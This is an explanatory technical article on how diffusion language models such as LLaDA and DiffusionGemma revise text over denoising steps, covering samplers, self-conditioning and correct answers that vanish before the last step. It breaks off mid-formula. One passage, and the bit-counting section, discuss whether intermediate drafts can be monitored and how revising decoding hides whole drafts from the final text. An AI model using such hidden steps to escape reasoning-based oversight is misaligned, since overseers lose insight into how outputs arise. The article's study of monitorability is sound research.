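# Reading the intermediate steps and overwritten tokens of diffusion language models

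## How diffusion language models write, and what the final text leaves out

A diffusion language model produces text by starting from noise and cleaning it up over several passes. Each pass can fill in or change many tokens (words or pieces of words) anywhere in a block of text, until the block is finished. Most language models are instead autoregressive, which means they write one token at a time from left to right and don't change a token once it is written.

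Diffusion language models borrow their method from image generation, where a model starts from random noise and removes it little by little. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, dates the first attempts with language to 2021. Those early models damaged text by swapping tokens for other symbols. In 2022 researchers tried turning each token into a list of numbers and adding noise to the numbers, but after 2023 nearly all new work went back to swapping tokens. Dieleman is unsure why, but mentions one measurement in which the numerical approach was 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive model. The numerical approach has recently begun to come back. The return to swapping tokens also made the intermediate steps easier to inspect, because anyone can print a half-finished state made of tokens and read it.

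The *canvas* is the block of positions that the model refines together. A *denoising step* is one pass of the model over the canvas, followed by an update of the tokens on it. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of states from the first canvas to the final text. Users usually see only the final text.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), by the DiffusionGemma team at Google DeepMind, includes an arithmetic problem that shows how a diffusion model's final text can omit its earlier mistakes. The team asked two models to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning after it. Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, wrote −1, worked through the problem, arrived at −25 and had to append a correction. DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model that the team made from Gemma 4, returned −25 and a tidy derivation. The whole process took five steps, during which its top prediction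 for the answer went from −1 to −15 to −25, but neither wrong answer appears in the final text.

### Learning to repair damaged text

Developers train a diffusion language model by repeatedly damaging texts, having the model restore them, and adjusting it according to how far its restorations are from the originals.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, did this with masks. Their model, LLaDA, has 8 billion parameters, and they trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text they drew a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1, then replaced each token, with probability $t$, by a special mask symbol. The model took in the damaged text and gave a probability for every possible token at every masked position. The training loss was

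$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_t^i=\mathrm{M}]\,\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\right]$$

where $x_0$ is the original text of length $L$, $x_t$ the damaged version and M the mask. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ restricts the sum to masked positions. About $tL$ positions carry a mask, so dividing by $t$ stops lightly damaged texts from counting for too little, and with this weighting the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, the quantity that autoregressive training minimises directly. Since $t$ ranges all the way from 0 to 1, the same model can serve at every stage of writing, from a blank canvas to a nearly complete one.

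DiffusionGemma's training damages text differently. It replaces each token, with probability $t$, with one drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, and it computes the loss over all positions instead of only the damaged ones. The replacements are not marked. In "the cat [mask] on the mat" the gap is obvious, but in "the cat tariff on the mat" the model's predictions also have to reflect which word was replaced, and a random replacement may happen to fit quite well.

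This affects how each model treats existing text. Every visible token is correct during LLaDA's training, and the loss does not reward fixing visible tokens. DiffusionGemma learns to correct visible tokens from the start of training, because any of them might be wrong.

### How LLaDA turns predictions into text

At each position, a trained model gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary. These probabilities are the *per-position distribution*. A separate program, the sampler, uses some of them to choose tokens and place them on the canvas.

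Samplers write a few tokens at a time because they draw each position separately, and tokens drawn separately may not fit together. If a sentence could equally well end in "ice cream" or "apple pie", separate draws for the last two words may yield "ice pie". After writing a few tokens, the sampler runs the model again on the new canvas so that the next predictions take those tokens into account.

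LLaDA starts from an answer made up entirely of masks. With 256 positions and 16 equal steps, the model first predicts all 256 tokens, and the sampler keeps 16 and discards the other 240. At the second step the model predicts those 240 positions again, and the sampler keeps another 16. In general, when moving from noise level $t$ down to $s$, the sampler discards a fraction $s/t$ of the latest predictions. Over all 16 steps the model makes 2,176 predictions, of which the sampler discards 1,920. In theory the sampler should choose which predictions to discard at random, but Nie and colleagues discard those with the lowest confidence. For longer answers, they can also divide the text into blocks and complete the blocks from left to right.

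They call this discarding "remasking", which can mislead readers because the discarded predictions were never on the canvas for the next step. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) specifies that LLaDA's sampler remasks a fraction of the *newly predicted* tokens, and *MDPO* (2025) notes that LLaDA's rules consider only positions that held a mask when the step began. A *committed token*, one that the sampler has written on the canvas and kept for the next step, is therefore permanent. Decoding of this kind is *monotone*. The word *remasking* is better kept for turning a committed token back into a mask so that the model predicts it again, which LLaDA's standard sampler never does.

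LLaDA's standard sampler cannot change a word once it has replaced a mask. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* attributes this rigidity to masking, but it comes from the sampler. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports experiments on the same LLaDA model with a sampler that withdraws committed tokens. The type of noise and the freedom to revise are therefore separate choices, though training with random tokens may prepare a model better for revision.

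### DiffusionGemma's loop

DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for any one token. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* specifies random-token noise "rather than masked diffusion", and *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026), an outside project that builds on the model, also describes a process with no mask state. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) incorrectly calls it a masked diffusion model. Where that paper says a position returns to being masked, the position actually receives a new random token. This error doesn't affect the paper's measurements, because Asaria and colleagues recorded them directly from the model's own sampler.

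The loop runs as follows.

1. The sampler fills a canvas of 256 positions with tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 262,144.
2. The model takes in the canvas, the user's prompt and a set of *self-conditioning* vectors, which carry its previous predictions and start at zero. It returns a distribution for each of the 256 positions. Every position can draw on every other, including later ones.
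3. If the distributions are confident enough and the top predictions have not changed since the previous step, the loop ends and the top prediction at each position becomes the text.
4. Otherwise the program converts the distributions into new self-conditioning vectors.
5. The sampler draws a candidate token at each position, accepts the candidates about which the model is least uncertain, and puts fresh random tokens everywhere else. The loop returns to point 2.

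The default limit is 48 steps, but the model uses about 12 on average, partly because of how it was trained. After teaching the model to denoise, the team added a second stage that rewarded good answers and, to increase speed, trained the model to reach them in fewer steps. The model now produces around 20 tokens per pass.

Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of 2,816 numbers that represents it inside the model. In self-conditioning, the program multiplies every embedding by the probability of its token at a given position and adds up the results. If the probabilities at a position are 70% for one token and 30% for another, its vector is 0.7 times the first embedding plus 0.3 times the second. A small network processes this vector, and the program then combines the output with the embedding of the token on the canvas at that position. The network's output is $z = \mathrm{FFW}(\hat{p}_0E)$,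 where $\hat{p}_0$ holds the probability distributions, $E$ holds the embeddings, and FFW is the network.

A prediction can therefore influence the next step without ever appearing on the canvas. LLaDA's next pass takes in only the prompt and the canvas, so the 1,920 discarded predictions in the example above have no effect after the sampler makes its choice. In *DiffusionGemma Explained*, an annotated reimplementation of the model, Gao suggests another use for the vectors. A random token that clashes with the previous distribution at its position is probably noise, so the model can use the comparison to identify which tokens to treat as masks.

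Acceptance depends on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is: $H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$. It is zero when one token has all the probability. The sampler sorts the positions from lowest entropy to highest and goes down the list, accepting each position as long as the entropies of those already accepted add up to no more than 0.1. This is a strict budget. A position with 99% on one token and 1% on another has an entropy of about 0.056, so if every position looked like that, the sampler would accept two and refuse the remaining 254. Large batches get through only when the model is all but certain of them. (The probabilities here are slightly sharpened ones. A setting called temperature, which falls from 0.8 towards 0.4 over the 48 possible steps, concentrates them on the likelier tokens.)

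In DiffusionGemma, acceptance also secures a token's place for only one more pass. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the sampler chooses the accepted set from scratch at every step. It can replace a token accepted at step 3 with noise at step 4 if the model has become less certain about that position. Even if the position remains accepted, the sampler draws the token again, so a different one can appear.

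The model writes text longer than 256 tokens one canvas at a time. Each finished canvas joins the prompt as fixed context, and the model starts a new canvas of random tokens. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark, DiffusionGemma's answers averaged 6,445 tokens when it reasoned at length before answering. That is roughly 25 canvases, each with its own short trajectory. The model can't revise a finished canvas, so any mistake left in it stays in the text. The model can only comment on the mistake in a later canvas, as an autoregressive model would.

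### Three records of the same step

"What the model had at step 3" can refer to three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

At each step, the canvas holds the actual tokens, including masks or random noise. The *predicted clean text* is the model's best guess for every position, though the sampler may never write most of those guesses to the canvas. The per-position distributions give the probability of every possible token at each position.

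In a simplified version of the earlier arithmetic problem, each possible answer is a single token. At an early step, the model might give 60% to −1, 30% to −15 and 10% to −25 (these numbers are invented). The model is so uncertain that the position has almost no chance of acceptance, so the next canvas has a random token there, perhaps "harbour". The predicted clean text has −1. The right answer, −25, appears only in the distribution, in third place, so whether the model "had" it at this step depends on which record one consults.

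The trace that the DiffusionGemma team published shows top predictions, shaded by confidence. This history of the predicted clean text supports the claim that −1 and −15 were the leading candidates in turn, but it does not by itself establish that the sampler ever put either number on the canvas. Both are still *overwritten tokens* in a broad sense, which covers any token that at some step was on the canvas or was the top prediction, but is absent from that place in the final text.

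Of the three records, the distributions contain the most information. Taking the most probable token at each position gives the predicted clean text, and combining the distributions with the sampler's random draws gives the next canvas. A single canvas or predicted text is not enough to recover the distributions. The distributions also take by far the most space to store, at 256 × 262,144, or about 67 million, probabilities per step.

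### Counting what is missing

We can roughly count how much the final text leaves out, but every figure in that count is an upper bound.

DiffusionGemma has a vocabulary of 262,144 (2¹⁸) tokens, so identifying one token takes at most 18 bits. A final text of 256 tokens therefore holds at most 256 × 18 = 4,608 bits.

A masked model with the same canvas and vocabulary might run for 16 steps with monotone decoding. Every committed token then stays in place, so the final text leaves out only the order of writing. A reader who knows the step at which the sampler wrote each token can rebuild every canvas from the final text. For example, the canvas after step 5 has the final tokens at all positions numbered 1 to 5 and masks everywhere else. A step number from 1 to 16 takes 4 bits, so the step numbers for the whole canvas take at most 1,024 bits, or 22% of the size of the text. If the sampler writes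 exactly 16 tokens at each step, fewer schedules are possible and about 976 bits are enough. A reader who also has the model and the prompt can feed each rebuilt canvas back in and recompute the predictions that the sampler discarded.

The shortcut doesn't work when the model can revise tokens freely. Any position may hold a different token at every step, so a reader can't infer an earlier canvas from a later one. Sixteen canvases could hold up to 16 × 4,608 = 73,728 bits, and the final text would hold one sixteenth of that.

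| | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Final text, 256 tokens | 4,608 bits |
| Extra needed to rebuild all 16 canvases, monotone masked decoding | 1,024 bits |
| All 16 canvases, free revision | 73,728 bits |

Real trajectories contain far fewer bits of meaningful content than the last figure, because language is predictable and neighbouring canvases have much in common once the text begins to settle. With random-token noise, each fresh random token takes 18 bits to write down, but those bits come from a random number generator and have nothing to do with the question. An early DiffusionGemma canvas can therefore take many bits to record but contain almost no meaningful text. So the count doesn't measure how much reasoning was lost. It does show that revising decoding can hide whole drafts, while monotone decoding can hide only the order in which the committed words arrived.

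### Recovering the steps

The final text leaves out the drafts, but they can in principle be kept, most simply by saving them as they appear. Asaria and colleagues attached a small recording function to DiffusionGemma's sampler, which logged the accepted positions and their entropies at each call without altering the output. Gao's reimplementation stores the model's full output at every step and uses it to plot the process.

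The other remedy is to run the model again. Gao points out that only the previous distributions and some fresh randomness need to pass from one step of DiffusionGemma to the next. The randomness comes from a generator that starts from a single number, the seed. The same weights, prompt, settings and seed should therefore reproduce the same trajectory. One short number could then replace those 73,728 bits, provided that somebody has kept the model.

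Replaying a run exactly is difficult, even with a fixed random seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes variation in the random draws, which a seed fixes, from variation in the arithmetic, which a seed does not fix. The arithmetic can differ between runs because computers round intermediate results, and the order of additions affects the rounding. On a shared server, that order can depend on how many other requests the machine is processing. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that when thousands of fixed-seed requests were sent to OpenAI's service, the outputs diverged rarely and at a small number of token positions. DiffusionGemma is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and the same paper lists this design as a further source of variation.

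In *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the diffusion model LLaDA under different conditions and found that individual answers changed. On a question about the average acceleration of two cyclists, LLaDA chose 0.2 km/h² at 8-bit precision and 6.0 km/h² at 16-bit precision. Both were wrong (the answer is 12.0), so the change did not affect the overall accuracy score. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share that LLaDA solved varied with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points between types of graphics processor. These experiments changed the set-up on purpose, so they don't measure how often a careful replay would fail, but they do indicate that a replay has to hold numerical precision, hardware and batch size fixed as well as the seed. Even a tiny discrepancy may matter, because it can push one position over the entropy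 budget, and the next pass then starts from a different canvas. A replay that produces the same final text may still have taken a different route, since different drafts can end in identical words.

All of this requires access to the model. Anyone can download DiffusionGemma and LLaDA, but the commercial models Gemini Diffusion and Mercury run only on their owners' servers, where outside users cannot log or replay the steps.

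Even if the intermediate steps are available, they may not be worth reading. A newcomer to the forum LessWrong raised this issue the day after Google demonstrated Gemini Diffusion in May 2025, in a post called *Which AI Safety techniques will be ineffective against diffusion models?*. Researchers monitor autoregressive models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out before they answer. The newcomer asked whether this method could extend to diffusion models or whether the intermediate states would be "too incoherent to monitor". One commenter guessed that the method would carry over badly, but admitted to having no deep technical knowledge.

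Besides asking whether an intermediate state is coherent, we can ask whether a person can read it, whether it predicts the outcome, whether later steps causally use it, and whether the series of states is enough to reconstruct how the text arose. The answers can differ for the same state. For example, LLaDA's discarded predictions are ordinary words that anyone can read, and they may well predict the final answer, but they are not passed to the model at the next step.

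## What a half-written sequence means: a test where the right answer can be computed

The four questions about an intermediate state work best as separate tests, because each needs a different kind of evidence.

A state is *readable* if a person can recognize its tokens as words relevant to the answer. In *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked LLaDA whether brain cells can move, gave it 128 masks to fill and looked at its predictions after one pass. The top predictions for the first few positions included "Yes" and "brain", which a person can read as the start of an answer.

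An intermediate state is *predictive* if it can be used to forecast the final text. When Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, its first pass gave nearly all the probability at every position beyond 55 to padding, the filler that follows the end of an answer. The finished answer had 50 tokens. The wording was still uncertain after that pass, so a reader could have forecast the answer's length but not its words.

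It is *causally used* if changing it changes what comes later, and only an intervention can establish that. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that re-masked tokens partway through LLaDA's denoising. Re-masking affected the outcome most within a particular window of steps, which came after the very beginning. The evidence comes from only three runs.

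Finally, a series of states is *sufficient* if someone can reconstruct from it how the text arose. Suppose LLaDA continues "The capital of France is" and a log records every token it writes. The log shows the order of the tokens, but not which earlier tokens led to "Paris". *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) treats finding such causes as a separate problem, "state-level attribution", where the prompt and the earlier states are the possible causes of an intermediate state.

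### The case for meaning

Take the partial text "Her flight landed in [mask] [mask]". Suppose each word is one token, and such sentences in the training data end with "Los Angeles" 40% of the time, "New York" 30% and "New Orleans" 30%.

For one masked position in one partial text, the average training loss of a masked model such as LLaDA comes down, apart from a weighting factor, to

$$-\sum_{v} q(v\mid x_{\text{vis}})\,\log p_\theta(v\mid x_t)$$

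where $x_t$ is the partial text including its masks, $x_{\text{vis}}$ is the visible part of it, and $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. The term $q(v\mid x_{\text{vis}})$ is how often $v$ fills this position among all the texts that match the visible tokens, and $p_\theta(v\mid x_t)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to $v$. The loss is smallest when the two agree. At the first gap, a model that gives 60% to "New" and 40% to "Los" has an average loss of 0.673, while an overconfident one that gives 90% and 10% has a loss of 0.984. So training pushes the model towards the real frequencies, and a partial text stands for a definite set of probabilities.

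These probabilities don't depend on how far the denoising has got, so the same canvas gives the same probabilities at step 3 and at step 30. SEDD, an earlier masked model, learned to estimate a ratio of probabilities that changed with the noise level. Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024) proved in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* that this ratio is $q(v\mid x_{\text{vis}})$ multiplied by the known factor $(1-t)/t$, where $t$ is the chance that training masks a token. Intuitively, training places masks at random, so a mask carries no information about the word under it. Ou and colleagues then removed the noise level from the network's inputs, and the resulting models outscored other diffusion models of their size on five benchmarks.

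We can also compute the probability of a whole completion. Writing "New" first and "York" second has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and writing them in the opposite order has probability 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the general rule that order does not affect the distribution of finished texts when the probabilities are exact and tokens are written one at a time.

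A real network only approximates the correct probabilities, and its errors vary with the order in which positions are filled. *DUEL* (2026) points out that the same trained network produces a different distribution of texts under each rule for choosing which positions to fill. A partial text therefore determines the network's probabilities at each position, but the distribution of whole completions also depends on the sampler.

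### The case against reading the top guesses as a draft

A single pass returns a separate distribution for each gap. In the example, the first gap gets "New" 60% and "Los" 40%, and the second gets "Angeles" 40%, "York" 30% and "Orleans" 30%. The predicted clean text takes the top guess at each gap, so it reads "Her flight landed in New Angeles", which has probability zero even though both distributions are exactly right.

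Drawing the two words separately gives the following results.

| Completion | True probability | Probability with separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| New York | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| New Orleans | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 0.24 |
| Los York | 0 | 0.12 |
| Los Orleans | 0 | 0.12 |

Almost half of the draws don't name a city, and Los Angeles drops from the most likely of the three real cities to the least likely.

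*Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) splits the total error of such a step into two parts. One part is the model's own error at each position. The other is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(x^S\mid x_{\text{vis}}),\ \prod_{i\in S} q(x^i\mid x_{\text{vis}})\Big)$$

where $S$ is the set of positions that the sampler fills together and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first. This second part contains no $p_\theta$, so better training can't reduce it. In the city example it is 0.673, which is the entire entropy of the first word, because anyone who has seen the second word can work out the first.

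Several papers give examples similar to "New Angeles". *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives one in which separate prediction makes "Harry Wars" more likely than "Harry Potter". Jin and colleagues show how a model that has seen only "He likes apple" and "I play tennis" can produce "I likes tennis". They also note that LLaDA gives "brain" enough probability at two neighbouring positions that it could output "brain brain".

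A prediction in a trace can change because the model has more context, not because it rejected an earlier answer. Suppose the sampler writes "New" as the first word. On the next pass, the probability of "Angeles" as the second word drops to zero, and "York" and "Orleans" rise to 50% each. On the first pass, the model estimated the second word without knowing the first, and on the next it estimated the word that follows "New". It favoured "New Angeles" on neither pass, so the drop doesn't show that it changed its mind about that phrase.

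The same caution applies to the numbers −1, −15 and −25 in DiffusionGemma's arithmetic trace. The model writes numbers digit by digit, so the top guess "−15" might combine a 1 from one candidate answer with a 5 from another. Engels and colleagues observed mixed drafts in DiffusionGemma, but that doesn't establish that −15 was one. The full distributions don't show whether it was either, because each position has its own separate distribution.

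Top guesses far from any visible text can also mislead. In the brain-cell example, the predictions at positions 12 to 29 were mostly punctuation marks and words like "the", and further on the model predicted the end of the text. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern with 100 other prompts. With so little nearby context, the best guess is whatever is common, so it would be a mistake to treat a distant "the" as part of a plan, even though it is readable.

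Samplers can limit the error from drawing tokens separately in the tokens they write. DiffusionGemma does this with an entropy budget. If the model's distributions are accurate, this error can't exceed the sum of the accepted positions' entropies with the largest left out, and the acceptance rule keeps that sum at or below 0.1. In the city example, the rule would accept only one of the two words. The predicted clean text has no such limit, because it includes the top guess for every position, however uncertain.

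Writing many uncertain tokens at once has a large effect on a real model's output. In *Enabling Approximate Joint Sampling in Diffusion LMs*, Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) had the masked model Dream-7B write text from a blank canvas and compared the results with what it wrote one token at a time. Their score, MAUVE, measures how similar two collections of text are, with a maximum of 1. It fell to 0.76 with two tokens per pass, 0.31 with four and 0.19 with eight.

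### Judging samplers against exact probabilities

Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, so with a real model it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from the network and how much from the sampler. In *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, Tang, Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a language whose true probabilities they could compute.

Their language is a Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the one before it. They counted which token follows which in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, using a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. For each token, they kept the 206 most common successors and added a one-in-10,000 chance that the next token is instead drawn according to how common each token is overall. The probabilities of this language are known exactly, although it is not English.

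For a single gap between tokens $a$ and $c$, the probability that $v$ belongs there is

$$p(v\mid a,c)=\frac{P(v\mid a)\,P(c\mid v)}{\sum_{u}P(u\mid a)\,P(c\mid u)}$$

where $P(v\mid a)$ is the chance that $v$ follows $a$, and $u$ runs over the vocabulary. For longer gaps, a standard procedure called the forward-backward algorithm passes the same kind of information inwards from the visible tokens on both sides. It gives the exact distribution at every masked position of any partial sequence.

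The researchers replaced the neural network in four samplers with this calculation. SEDD's and MDLM's samplers fill positions at random and never revise them. ReMDM's can mask committed tokens again, and LLaDA's keeps the predictions with the highest confidence. Each sampler generated 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens in 8 to 1,024 steps. The main metric, transition KL, measures how far the frequencies with which one token follows another in the output differ from the true frequencies, so lower is better.

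| Sampler | 8 steps | 64 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDD | 1.08 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| MDLM | 1.07 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| ReMDM | 1.08 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| LLaDA | 1.32 | 1.24 | 1.33 |

Sequences drawn directly from the chain, left to right, scored 0.25. This is above zero presumably because the sample is small. The 512 sequences contain about 524,000 pairs of neighbours, while the chain has about 844,000 main transitions to check. In a version with only 27 characters, direct sampling scored 0.003.

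With 8 steps, a sampler writes 128 tokens at a time, and the first three samplers all did badly despite having perfect information about every position. About 8.5% of the neighbouring pairs MDLM wrote were ones the chain almost never produces, like "New Angeles" in English. With one token per step, the share was 0.01%, the same as for direct sampling. ReMDM's ability to revise didn't help, but the researchers capped its chance of withdrawing a token at 2% per step, so the experiment barely tested heavy revision.

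Unlike the other samplers, LLaDA's stayed far from the right answer even at one token per step, where drawing tokens separately no longer causes errors. Tang and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on confidence. LLaDA's learned confidence scores reflect much about language that a Markov chain lacks, and when the sampler used the chain's probabilities instead, it relied on a small set of common transitions.

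There may also be a simpler bias. The order in which positions are filled makes no difference as long as the choice of position doesn't depend on the tokens just drawn, but LLaDA's rule favours positions where the draw happened to be a likely token. For example, two unrelated gaps might each have a 10% chance of a rare word. If a sampler draws a token for each gap, keeps the one with the higher probability (choosing at random in a tie) and redraws the other, the rare word appears at each gap only 5.5% of the time.

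Separate draws also cause errors in real language, where words depend on each other over much longer distances than in a chain where only neighbours matter. Bansal and Sanghavi's results with Dream-7B support this. The sizes of the errors don't transfer, because a prompt narrows down the answer and many samplers delay filling in tokens when the model is uncertain. LLaDA's score transfers least, because the experiment removed the learned confidence that its sampler relies on.

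At every step, the samplers had the exact probabilities for each position given the partial sequence. The error arose when they combined those separate probabilities into a text.

### Tokens that the training never checks

The discussion so far concerns masked positions, but the city example also shows a problem with visible ones. If a sampler writes "New Angeles", no training text matches the canvas any more, so $q$ is undefined. The model still returns probabilities for the remaining masked positions, but they don't correspond to any real set of completions.

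Masked training also does not teach the model to flag errors in visible tokens, because the loss covers only masked positions. Ou and colleagues describe only the outputs at masked positions as meaningful and do not use the rest.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether these unused outputs can reveal errors. They took working programs and replaced between one and five tokens with others of the same type, such as one variable name for another, keeping only the programs that then failed their tests. They gave each damaged program to a model, with no tokens masked, and measured the probability the model assigned to each existing token. If the model could detect errors, it should have given a wrong token the lowest probability.

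With a single error, this happened 17.8% of the time for LLaDA and 9.4% for Dream-7B. The wrong token was among the five lowest 77% of the time for LLaDA and 59% for Dream-7B, so the outputs contain some information about where the error is, but usually not enough to identify it. When the researchers masked every token with a probability of 90% or less and had Dream-7B predict those tokens again, 77.6% of the programs passed after one round but only 73.2% after four, because the repair procedure often replaced correct tokens and left the errors unchanged.

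To find out whether the training objective was responsible, Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of LLaDA for 2,000 more steps on the same data. They trained one with the ordinary masked loss. For the other, they also replaced some visible tokens with random ones and added a loss at those positions. On damaged programs from HumanEval, the original LLaDA gave the wrong token the lowest probability 16.5% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the copy trained with the ordinary loss and 60.8% for the copy trained with the added loss.

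This is strong evidence that the missing supervision matters, though each copy was trained only once. Across all four sets of programs, ordinary training also raised the rate, from 17.3% to 39.3%, but the corrected copy reached 69.1%. The corrective method's advantage shrinks for mistakes that look natural. When each wrong token was chosen from the original model's own top five predictions, the method kept only about half of its lead at ranking an error lowest.

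A committed token in LLaDA is therefore poor evidence of what the model would predict at that position now. The sampler chose it using probabilities computed from an earlier canvas and can't remove it. The probability that the model currently gives to that token is also poor evidence, because the training loss covered only masked positions. Masking that one position, leaving the rest of the canvas unchanged and running the model again gives a better measure of the current prediction, because the model was trained to predict masked tokens.

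Even in the corrected copy of LLaDA, "confidence" can mean either the probability the model gives the token that is present or the probability it gives its top prediction. At damaged positions, the first averaged 19% and the second 87%. A log that stores only the highest probability at each position would show that the model was confident, but not that it was confident in a different token from the one present.

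When a token stays on DiffusionGemma's canvas, a model trained to correct visible tokens has sampled that position again and kept the token. The token may still be wrong, but the fact that it stayed is better evidence of the model's current predictions than it would be in LLaDA.

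## Correct answers that vanish before the last step in LLaDA

LLaDA's sampler discards most of the model's predictions, some of which are better than the text that replaces them. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on math problems, using LLaDA-8B-Instruct (the version trained to follow instructions) and its successor, LLaDA-1.5.

At every step they took the predicted clean text and read off the final answer as if the run had stopped there. A run of 64 steps gives up to 64 answers, at no extra cost, because the model makes these predictions anyway. The *final pass rate* is the share of questions for which the last answer is correct. The *ever-pass rate* is the share for which at least one answer is correct:

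$$\text{EverPass}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{k\le t}\, e_{i,k}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $e_{i,k}$ is 1 if the answer to question $i$ at step $k$ is correct, and 0 otherwise.

On the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, LLaDA-8B-Instruct wrote 128 tokens in 64 steps. It had the correct answer at some step on 80.5% of the questions, but at the last step on only 68.5%. It therefore lost a correct answer on 12% of all questions, or 38% of those it finally got wrong. On one question, it had the correct answer, 25, at step 55 but had changed it to 2 by step 64. Wang and colleagues call this *temporal oscillation* and found it on all four of their benchmarks.

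| Benchmark | Final, 128 tokens | Ever, 128 tokens | Final, 512 tokens | Ever, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.5% | 80.5% | 78.2% | 80.3% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 27.4% | 40.2% | 35.8% | 47.2% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 84.0% | 91.3% | 84.7% | 86.7% |
| Countdown (reach a target from given numbers) | 20.3% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 21.1% |

The effect also appears in other researchers' runs. In *MetaState*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) ran LLaDA-8B-Instruct with 256 steps on a subset of GSM8K. The answer was correct at some step for 79% of the problems, but correct at the last step for only 63%.

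### What is overwritten

LLaDA's committed tokens stay fixed, so at least part of the answer 25 was still an uncommitted prediction, and a later prediction for the same position was different.

One GSM8K run shows how this can happen. Millie spends $18 on supplies for 36 cups of lemonade and sells four cups an hour at $1 each, so she needs nine hours to sell them all and makes a profit of $2 an hour. At step 54, the predicted text subtracted an hourly cost of $2 from hourly revenue of $4 and gave the right answer, 2. By step 61, the cost had changed to $3 and the text read "$4 - $3 = $2", but the answer was still 2. At step 62, the result of the subtraction and the final answer both changed to 1.

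The last change corrected the arithmetic, since 1 follows from the $3. The error was the $3 itself, which the sampler had probably committed to by then. The prediction at step 61 counts towards the ever-pass rate even though its own working doesn't support it.

Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, tested whether committed reasoning influences an answer that is still open. They gave Dream, LLaDA and the newer iLLaDA multiple-choice questions that require combining several facts. At step 20 of 32, they inserted the relevant evidence into a reserved part of the canvas. At step 24, they masked either the answer alone or both the answer and the preceding reasoning, then let the model fill in the masked positions. The new answers were correct 55.6% of the time when the old reasoning was kept and 96.7% of the time when it was masked too.

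Rewriting more text might help by itself, so they ran the same comparison without useful evidence and subtracted the difference, which left an advantage of 49.6 points. When they inserted false evidence instead, masking the reasoning led the models to adopt the false answer 90% of the time, so the procedure made the models follow whatever evidence was present. On questions with free-form short answers, the effect was 46 points in LLaDA and 63 in iLLaDA, but only 1 in Dream.

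The committed reasoning is therefore causally used, unlike a vanished answer, which LLaDA's next pass never receives.

### How much could be luck

The ever-pass rate counts a correct answer at any step, while the final pass rate counts only the last answer, so some gap is inevitable. Suppose a question has ten plausible answers and a model picks among them at random. If its guess changes three times during a run without returning to an earlier value, the run contains four different answers. The correct one is among them 40% of the time and comes last 10% of the time, so random guessing alone produces a 30-point gap. On a yes-or-no question, every run that changes its answer even once counts as an ever-pass, because it has included both answers.

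Counting all 64 steps as separate guesses would overstate the role of luck, since neighbouring predictions share almost all their context. The chance of a lucky correct answer depends on how many different answers a run goes through. Wang and colleagues don't give a chance baseline, but some of their results are hard to explain by luck alone. Although the 512-token runs had 256 steps, four times as many as the 128-token runs, the gap shrank from 12.0 points to 2.1 on GSM8K and from 12.8 to 11.4 on MATH500. The length of the text also changed, so this isn't a clean test. On SVAMP, accuracy fell noticeably between steps 3 and 20 before it recovered, so the model lost more right answers than it found over those steps.

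A fair baseline would also count how often a wrong answer that the model often gives to a question appears in runs that end correctly. If these wrong answers appear and vanish as often as correct ones, the gap mostly measures how much the model's answer changes between steps.

Ordinary language models also change their answers during reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that when such models were forced to answer multiple-choice and numerical questions at intermediate points in their reasoning, the answer briefly changed and then reverted about three times per reasoning trace.

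### Voting across steps

If correct answers tended to last longer than wrong ones, a vote across the steps could recover them. Wang and colleagues tried this with the rule

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_{k=1}^{T} w_k\,\mathbf{1}[a_k=a]$$

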